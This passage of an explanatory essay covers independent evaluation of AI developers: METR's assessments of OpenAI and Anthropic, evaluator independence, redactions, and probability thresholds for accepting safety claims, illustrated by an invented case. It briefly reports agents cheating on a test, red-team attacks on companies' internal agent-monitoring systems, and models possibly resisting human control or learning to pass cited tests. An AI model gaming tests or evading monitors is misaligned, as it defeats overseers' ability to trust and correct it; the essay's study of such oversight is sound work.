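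Readers can't recount the 1,200 agents or sort the messages again without the underlying files. METR described its methods in an appendix but didn't publish its code or the instructions it gave its AI analysts. Readers also have to trust that OpenAI handed over the relevant records. OpenAI provided more when METR asked, and there is no sign that it deliberately held any back, but METR acknowledges that its data missed a small fraction of the activity.

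METR also admits to a conflict of interest that would not show up in a redaction log. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. Disclosing the conflict helps, but the pressure will remain as long as companies can refuse to let investigators in.

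### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far more time for its November assessment of Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and its data covered training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae. But the public learned less about the evidence than it had from the OpenAI investigation.

| | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How did agents behave during one incident? | How much was AI speeding up the company's research? |
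| Time | Six days on the premises | About eleven weeks |
| Main evidence | Messages and transcripts | Internal data and interviews |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of models | None |
| Missing from the public report | Most of the raw reasoning and some figures | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The subject matter explains much of the difference. OpenAI could let METR describe how agents cheated on a test without revealing how it trains models, but evidence about what speeds up AI research is valuable to any competitor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material.

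METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up at the time to the use of AI, but was also very uncertain about that figure. The estimate of the speed-up may be too high because the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, or because progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, was unusually slow. Readers can weigh reasons like these, but they can't narrow the range themselves because they don't have most of the data behind it.

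In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though Anthropic had judged otherwise. This published disagreement is good evidence that METR could reach its own verdict, but outsiders still can't tell which of them was right.

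### Who does the work and who pays

METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies it evaluates. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Taking no fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, the one that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits when factories paid their own auditors. But METR still needs the companies' permission to see their models and data. Reuters quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

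The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has tried to define independence in a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including that evaluators have enough technical access to assess what they are studying. The company under review must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and they fill in a checklist where they state, for example, whether anyone on the team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

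Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of holes:

- The employment question covers only current jobs. Someone who left the company last month, or is negotiating to join it, can answer "no".
- The rule against financial control applies to the company under review but not to its competitors.
- Some ties to relatives, friends and colleagues fall outside the checklist.
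- An evaluator may soften a report in the hope of being invited back.
- Donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman points out that one evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet METR could still record "no" for simultaneous employment. He also notes that in November OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to non-public information. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. He acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it, and that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

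Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could include the same question. The standard's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could already cover a job offer, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure, which lets readers take the talks into account. But a checklist should include direct questions about the conflicts most likely to matter, because a less careful evaluator might answer only those questions.

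People involved with the Forum had pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1 after he criticized the group in an earlier post. The standard answers part of that criticism, since it shows that the members have at least agreed on some rules. But it can't do much about evaluators' hope of being invited back, because disclosing that hope doesn't remove it. An evaluator would be much freer to criticize a company that had to admit evaluators and couldn't choose which ones.

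Governments can set such conditions by law. The 2025 text of AB 1405, a California bill, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct. SB 813, another California bill from that year, originally offered developers a defense against some injury lawsuits if an approved private organization had certified their model. That would give companies a strong incentive to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The rules on who may issue a certificate should therefore be stricter when it provides more legal protection.

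### Who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Late that month, AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page voluntary pledge lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, and Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't explain how the evaluations should work, so a company could honor it with almost any arrangement.

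Evaluators published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions, which are control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed the letter.

In October Reuters reported that the private negotiations looked different from the promises. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared embedded evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The parties were discussing whether to have employees watch evaluators work and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

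Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that it redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

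These replies do not refute all of the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and neither company gave up redaction. Anthropic's position may have been changing, since one source told Reuters that its talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

A week later Anthropic published more specific terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

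| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object in public |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Six METR employees have third-tier access, which includes company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions. SecureBio has first-tier access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, but in October the two companies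 were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

METR's November assessment was separate from the embedded program and began well before it, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. The assessment still shows the limits of a promise not to veto findings. When the subject of an investigation is a trade secret, redactions can leave readers with little more than the conclusion. The right to challenge redactions in public helps, because readers at least learn which conclusions they can't check.

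If a company must approve each report in the first tier, it may release mainly the favorable ones, as happened with antidepressant trials before public registration. Registering every evaluation when it begins, along with its question and expected completion date, would largely solve this.

Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter more after the OpenAI dismissals linked to contact with evaluators, because employees who fear for their jobs may not mention a problem in front of a manager.

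### When a finding expires

METR's view that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe isn't evidence about the company's later models unless someone shows that the differences between them don't matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing different subjects on different schedules. Auditors would periodically examine a company's management and safety culture in depth, since these change slowly. A major release or a serious incident would trigger an additional review. Software would continuously check things that can change overnight, such as how a model responds to customers' programs.

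Reports of weaknesses can also become outdated. METR and Redwood spent three weeks in 2026 attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In a similar exercise, METR found new weaknesses in Anthropic's system. Once a company fixes those weaknesses, the old report no longer describes its defenses, but readers can't be confident that the fixes worked until someone repeats the attacks.

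Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attach conditions to each finding. These conditions should name specific events, for example "This conclusion lapses when the company gives its internal agents internet access." An event is more useful than a date, although a date is a sensible backstop in case nobody reports the event.

### Verdicts or evidence

People who want more outside scrutiny disagree about what it should produce. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' safety claims, judge their practices against relevant standards and publish conclusions that others can rely on. They argue that publishing information can't create enough trust by itself, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and most people couldn't interpret them. Investors rely on financial audits in the same way, usually without asking to see a company's invoices.

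Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to audit AI developers the way financial auditors check companies' accounts. Cotra works at METR and was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, but wrote in a personal capacity. Financial auditors have accounting rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies' claims about this are too general to prove or disprove, and no company makes claims that cover all the important questions. A model may also have learned during training to do well on the tests a company cites.

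Cotra wants outsiders to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about the risks, devise tests for them, and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Companies could then learn safety methods from one another in enough detail to copy them. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would benefit less from hiring a friendly one. People would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they wouldn't have to accept the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions.

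Anthropic redacted evidence from the November assessment because it might help competitors, which makes the assessment a hard case for Cotra's view that companies should learn from each other's evidence. The two aims are partly compatible. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI agents would mostly help other companies monitor theirs. Companies have a much better case for withholding an account of what speeds up training, because it would help competitors build more powerful models sooner.

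The disagreement is also narrower than it appears. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria, explain their reasoning and publish at least a summary or a redacted report. Cotra thinks verification is a valuable goal for later and accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

For now, the better choice depends on the question. An auditor who has seen the records can say in a sentence whether a company ran the tests it described, kept its monitoring switched on or reported every incident, because those questions have definite answers. There is no agreed test yet for whether a model would resist human control if it had the chance, so an evaluator's verdict on that is only an informed opinion. Readers should expect to see much more of the evidence behind such a verdict, and should trust it less when they can't.

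## Reaching a verdict on incomplete evidence

Even after an outside check, most readers won't be certain whether a claim is true. A regulator still has to decide whether to rely on it, and a buyer has to decide whether to sign the contract. How sure they need to be depends on how bad it would be to accept a false claim or to reject a true one.

### How costs set the bar

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *A* the cost of accepting it if it is false, and *R* the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pR*. Accepting is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, which rearranges to

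*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

Accepting a claim is justified when its probability exceeds the harm of wrongly accepting it divided by the sum of the harms of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting it. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly accepting the claim is 99 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 99/(99 + 1), or 99%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* uses this reasoning to explain why criminal courts require more proof than civil ones. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, jurors should be at least 90% sure. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) used similar reasoning to work out how probable a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm.

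People who agree about the evidence can still set different bars for acting on it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, added patients' values to the medical rule. In their model, if a patient minds a serious bleed twice as much as a blood clot, the risk of another clot must be twice as high to justify a blood thinner as it would be for someone who minds both equally. An AI developer earns money from a release and would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so it will tend to set a lower bar for release than the public would, which is a good reason not to let it set the bar alone.

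Nobody knows exactly how much harm a wrong verdict would do, but rough estimates are often enough. If one official thinks wrongly accepting a claim is 10 times as harmful as wrongly rejecting it, and another thinks it is 1,000 times as harmful, the first needs to be about 91% sure of the claim to accept it and the second about 99.9% sure. Both would reject a claim that is 60% likely to be true.

Arguments with many steps need particular care, because two independent claims that are each 70% probable have only a 49% chance of both being true. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August risk report has eight numbered claims. If all eight were required, and each were independently 95% probable, the conclusion would be only 66% probable. The argument is stronger than that, because some of its claims are that safeguards would probably limit the harm if other claims were false.

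### Verdicts between yes and no

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hypothetical employer whose AI model predicts which applicants would stay for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject those applicants automatically. Under the paper's standard, the employer would have to withdraw the claim about diligence, because the model never measured it. The employer might still be able to claim that the model predicts who will stay, but only for applicants similar to its past hires until someone tests the model on a wider group.

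This is more useful than a yes or no, and it works for most AI claims. The examples in this table are invented.

| Verdict | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a narrower claim | The evidence supports only part of the claim | "The model refused all our test prompts" replaces "The model is safe" |
| Accept for a limited use | The evidence covers one setting, or mistakes there are cheap | The model drafts messages that a nurse checks, but doesn't advise patients alone |
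| Accept until a date or a model change | The evidence is good but will go out of date | Approval lapses after six months, or when the developer adds internet access |
| Treat as unproven | The evidence is too weak to rely on | The company reports one good score and no method |
| Investigate | More evidence is affordable and could change the decision | The buyer runs a two-week trial |
| Suspend reliance | New evidence contradicts the claim | Customers' records show far more errors than the tests did |

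A limit on use has to reach the people who use the system. Mukundan and colleagues want it in the software's interface and in staff procedures, because a warning that appears only in technical documents may have little effect. They also want someone to have the authority to suspend use.

An unproven claim may still be true. A rumor that a suspect spent the evening in a bar is weak evidence that he was there, but it is hardly evidence that he was somewhere else. It helps to record how much evidence a probability is based on. A reader who has seen almost no evidence might say 50%, and so might one who has seen two large tests that disagree, but the first should expect to revise the figure much more.

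Pauker and Kassirer also calculated when a doctor should order a test. Their method sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between.

A hospital choosing an AI scheduling tool could do the same. Suppose buying a bad tool would cost it $900,000 and missing a good one would cost $100,000, so it needs to be 90% confident that the tool is good before buying. A trial costs $20,000, and a good tool would pass it 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. The trial is worth paying for if the hospital starts out between about 61% and 96% confident. At 40%, even a pass would raise its confidence only to 86%, so it would reject the tool whatever the result. Manheim points out in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that information has no value if it doesn't change what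 anyone does.

### How much silence should count

To judge a redaction, a reader can ask how likely the company would be to withhold the material if its claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Nearly every developer would withhold a model's detailed answers about a dangerous virus, whether or not the answers supported its claim, so the omission is no reason for suspicion.

Publishing the number of attempts per question wouldn't help an attacker, so security is not a good reason to withhold it. Suppose 20% of developers with good results would refuse to share it when asked, compared with 80% of those with bad results. A refusal would then divide the odds that the claim is true by four, so a reader who was 50% confident should drop to 20%. An omission that nobody has asked about is much weaker evidence, since even the most detailed reports leave out a lot.

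Readers shouldn't hold secrecy against a company that has a good reason for it, but they still can't treat the hidden evidence as support. One example is OpenAI's handling of a test in November 2026. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards. It withheld their findings because these could draw attention to harmful ideas, but it published their overall verdict that the model "shows weakness" at this task. The secrecy is reasonable, but the verdict is only modest evidence of that weakness because it comes from two people whose work outsiders can't see.

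Legal scholars have asked who is to blame when evidence is missing. In a well-known puzzle, a bus hits a color-blind woman in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. If she sues that company with only this statistic as evidence, a court might reasonably wonder why she didn't look for anything better. In another, nobody can show which spectators paid to see a rodeo because the rodeo issued no tickets. An AI developer can be blamed for hiding which model it tested, but not for lacking a direct measurement of the risk of a rare disaster, because nobody has one.

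Inferring the worst from silence is fair when four conditions hold:

- The company has the evidence.
- It could show the evidence to a confidential reviewer without serious harm.
- Someone with a legitimate interest has asked for it specifically.
- The company has refused without an adequate reason.

If any of these is missing, "unproven" is the fairer verdict.

This rule would help people who challenge AI systems in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that their cases often fail before trial because they need evidence to justify a demand for the company's records, and they can only get that evidence from the records. The request has to be specific, or a competitor could demand every document a company owns and treat its refusal as an admission.

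### Whether to wait for strong evidence before regulating

Governments face a similar choice when they write rules. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by 17 researchers, says that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. It warns that major laws could do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the risks. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly object that no past data exists to check estimates of the risk from human-level AI.

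In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Companies hold much of it and may prefer not to create more. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw can hurt the company in a later lawsuit. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research as a way to delay regulation.

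A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Nine successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28%, because a shuttle that risky would still survive nine flights about 5% of the time.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI (such as a ban on releasing certain models), from process rules, which govern how they do it (such as a duty to register models or report incidents). They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. California has since required some of the others.

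They also report that five of the statement's 17 writers had company ties that it didn't disclose. Readers should have known this, but the ties don't make the argument wrong. The tobacco comparison also has limits. Hiscott (2025) makes much the same case against waiting in *Smokescreen*, but acknowledges that some leaders of AI companies openly discuss the dangers, though perhaps partly to gain influence over the rules.

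The better objection to early rules is the burden they impose. Registering a model takes little effort, but risk assessments and outside reviews could seriously strain a small developer. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), EU law requires that a regulator's demand suit its purpose and that its burden not clearly outweigh its benefit.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2024 statement also supports testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in them. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models took a middle position, arguing that carefully tailored policy can speed up the research that later policy needs. The present evidence gives governments a strong case for requiring records and incident reports now. Permanent bans need much more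 evidence, and temporary limits need an amount somewhere in between.

### Acting on a warning

Anyone who requires strong evidence before accepting an assurance should be willing to act on a warning supported by weaker evidence. If an official must be 99% sure that a model is safe before relying on that claim, a 2% chance that the model is dangerous is enough reason not to rely on it.

How probable a danger must be to justify a precaution depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a danger, if real, would cause $1 billion in harm that a precaution would prevent. A short delay costing $10 million is worthwhile if the danger is at least 1% likely to be real, but a permanent withdrawal costing $500 million is worthwhile only if that probability is at least 50%.

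Companies already act on warnings that fall short of proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several developers, including Anthropic, added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out help with biological weapons. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support" weapons development. Waiting for proof that they were building a weapon would have been reckless, though such a low standard of evidence will sometimes block innocent researchers.

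Anyone can justify almost any precaution by speculating about a large enough disaster. If the harm were $1 trillion, a $10 million delay would break even at a probability of 0.001%, which nobody can reliably distinguish from zero. A warning should therefore come with specific evidence, such as a log or a dangerous answer that others can reproduce, and the first response should be easy to reverse.

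### An invented case from start to finish

This case, including its probabilities, is invented. A developer announces that its new model "gives no meaningful help with biological weapons". Its report describes 300 trials with no failures but redacts the prompts, model version, test conditions and scoring, without giving a reason. It also quotes three biologists who praise the model as safe.

A regulator restates the developer's claim as "The released model, with its safeguards on, does not make a biology graduate noticeably more likely to complete any key step toward a weapon than internet search would." The developer still has to say how much "noticeably" is, and whether the claim holds if an attacker gets past the safeguards.

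The developer has the records, so it bears the burden of proof. The regulator judges that wrongly accepting the claim would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, so it should accept the claim only if it is at least 99% confident that the claim is true.

The regulator starts at even odds because evidence about other models points both ways. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI determined that both models meet its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Homeland Security News Wire summarizes an analysis of a 2025 laboratory study in which AI models didn't improve novices' performance, partly because the models often gave wrong advice, though models have improved a great deal since then.

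The developer chose the three biologists. The regulator doesn't know how many others the developer asked or whether these three tried to get dangerous help, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.1 for their praise.

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the trials were independent and the rate is applied only to similar prompts. The model could also have passed by refusing to answer, even if it had the knowledge being tested.

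SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why the missing conditions matter. It describes tests of whether the model would help people evade screening. Every version with full safeguards refused, but an early version with its external filters turned off rarely did, so the model itself offered little protection if the filters failed. Tests of only the fully protected versions would have missed this problem. OpenAI later supplied an updated version that refused every request.

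The regulator estimates that the hypothetical developer would report a clean result 90% of the time if its claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together with the praise, this brings the odds that the claim is true to 1.65 to 1, a probability of about 62%.

Outsiders can try to make the model fail, but they can't confirm that it never will, so the regulator asks to see the redacted material confidentially. If the developer refuses without giving a reason, and the earlier figures for refusals apply, confidence falls to about 29%. If the developer cooperates, confidence rises to 94% after one evaluation with a likelihood ratio of 9, and to just over 99% after a second, independent evaluation with the same ratio.

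**Reach a verdict.** The regulator has the power to demand records and writes:

> The claim that the model gives no meaningful help is unproven. The developer may say only that it saw no failures in 300 of its own trials. Within 30 days, it must show our cleared reviewers the prompts, model version, test conditions and scoring. It must keep its strictest biological safeguards on until we decide. Any approval will lapse if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards.

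The buyer is an insurance company that wants to summarize customers' letters. The weapons claim has little to do with that job, so it writes:

> We accept the model for summarizing letters only, after a trial on our own files. The vendor must tell us before it changes the model. We will not repeat its safety claim to our customers.

A laboratory that works with viruses should be stricter, because its staff would ask the model about the subjects the redacted tests covered.

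The newspaper reader can't demand anything, but can still reach a sensible conclusion:

The company probably ran 300 tests without a failure, but it hasn't shown that those tests would have caught a dangerous model. I therefore don't know whether this model could help someone make a weapon. A report from a named outside evaluator would change my mind much more than further praise.
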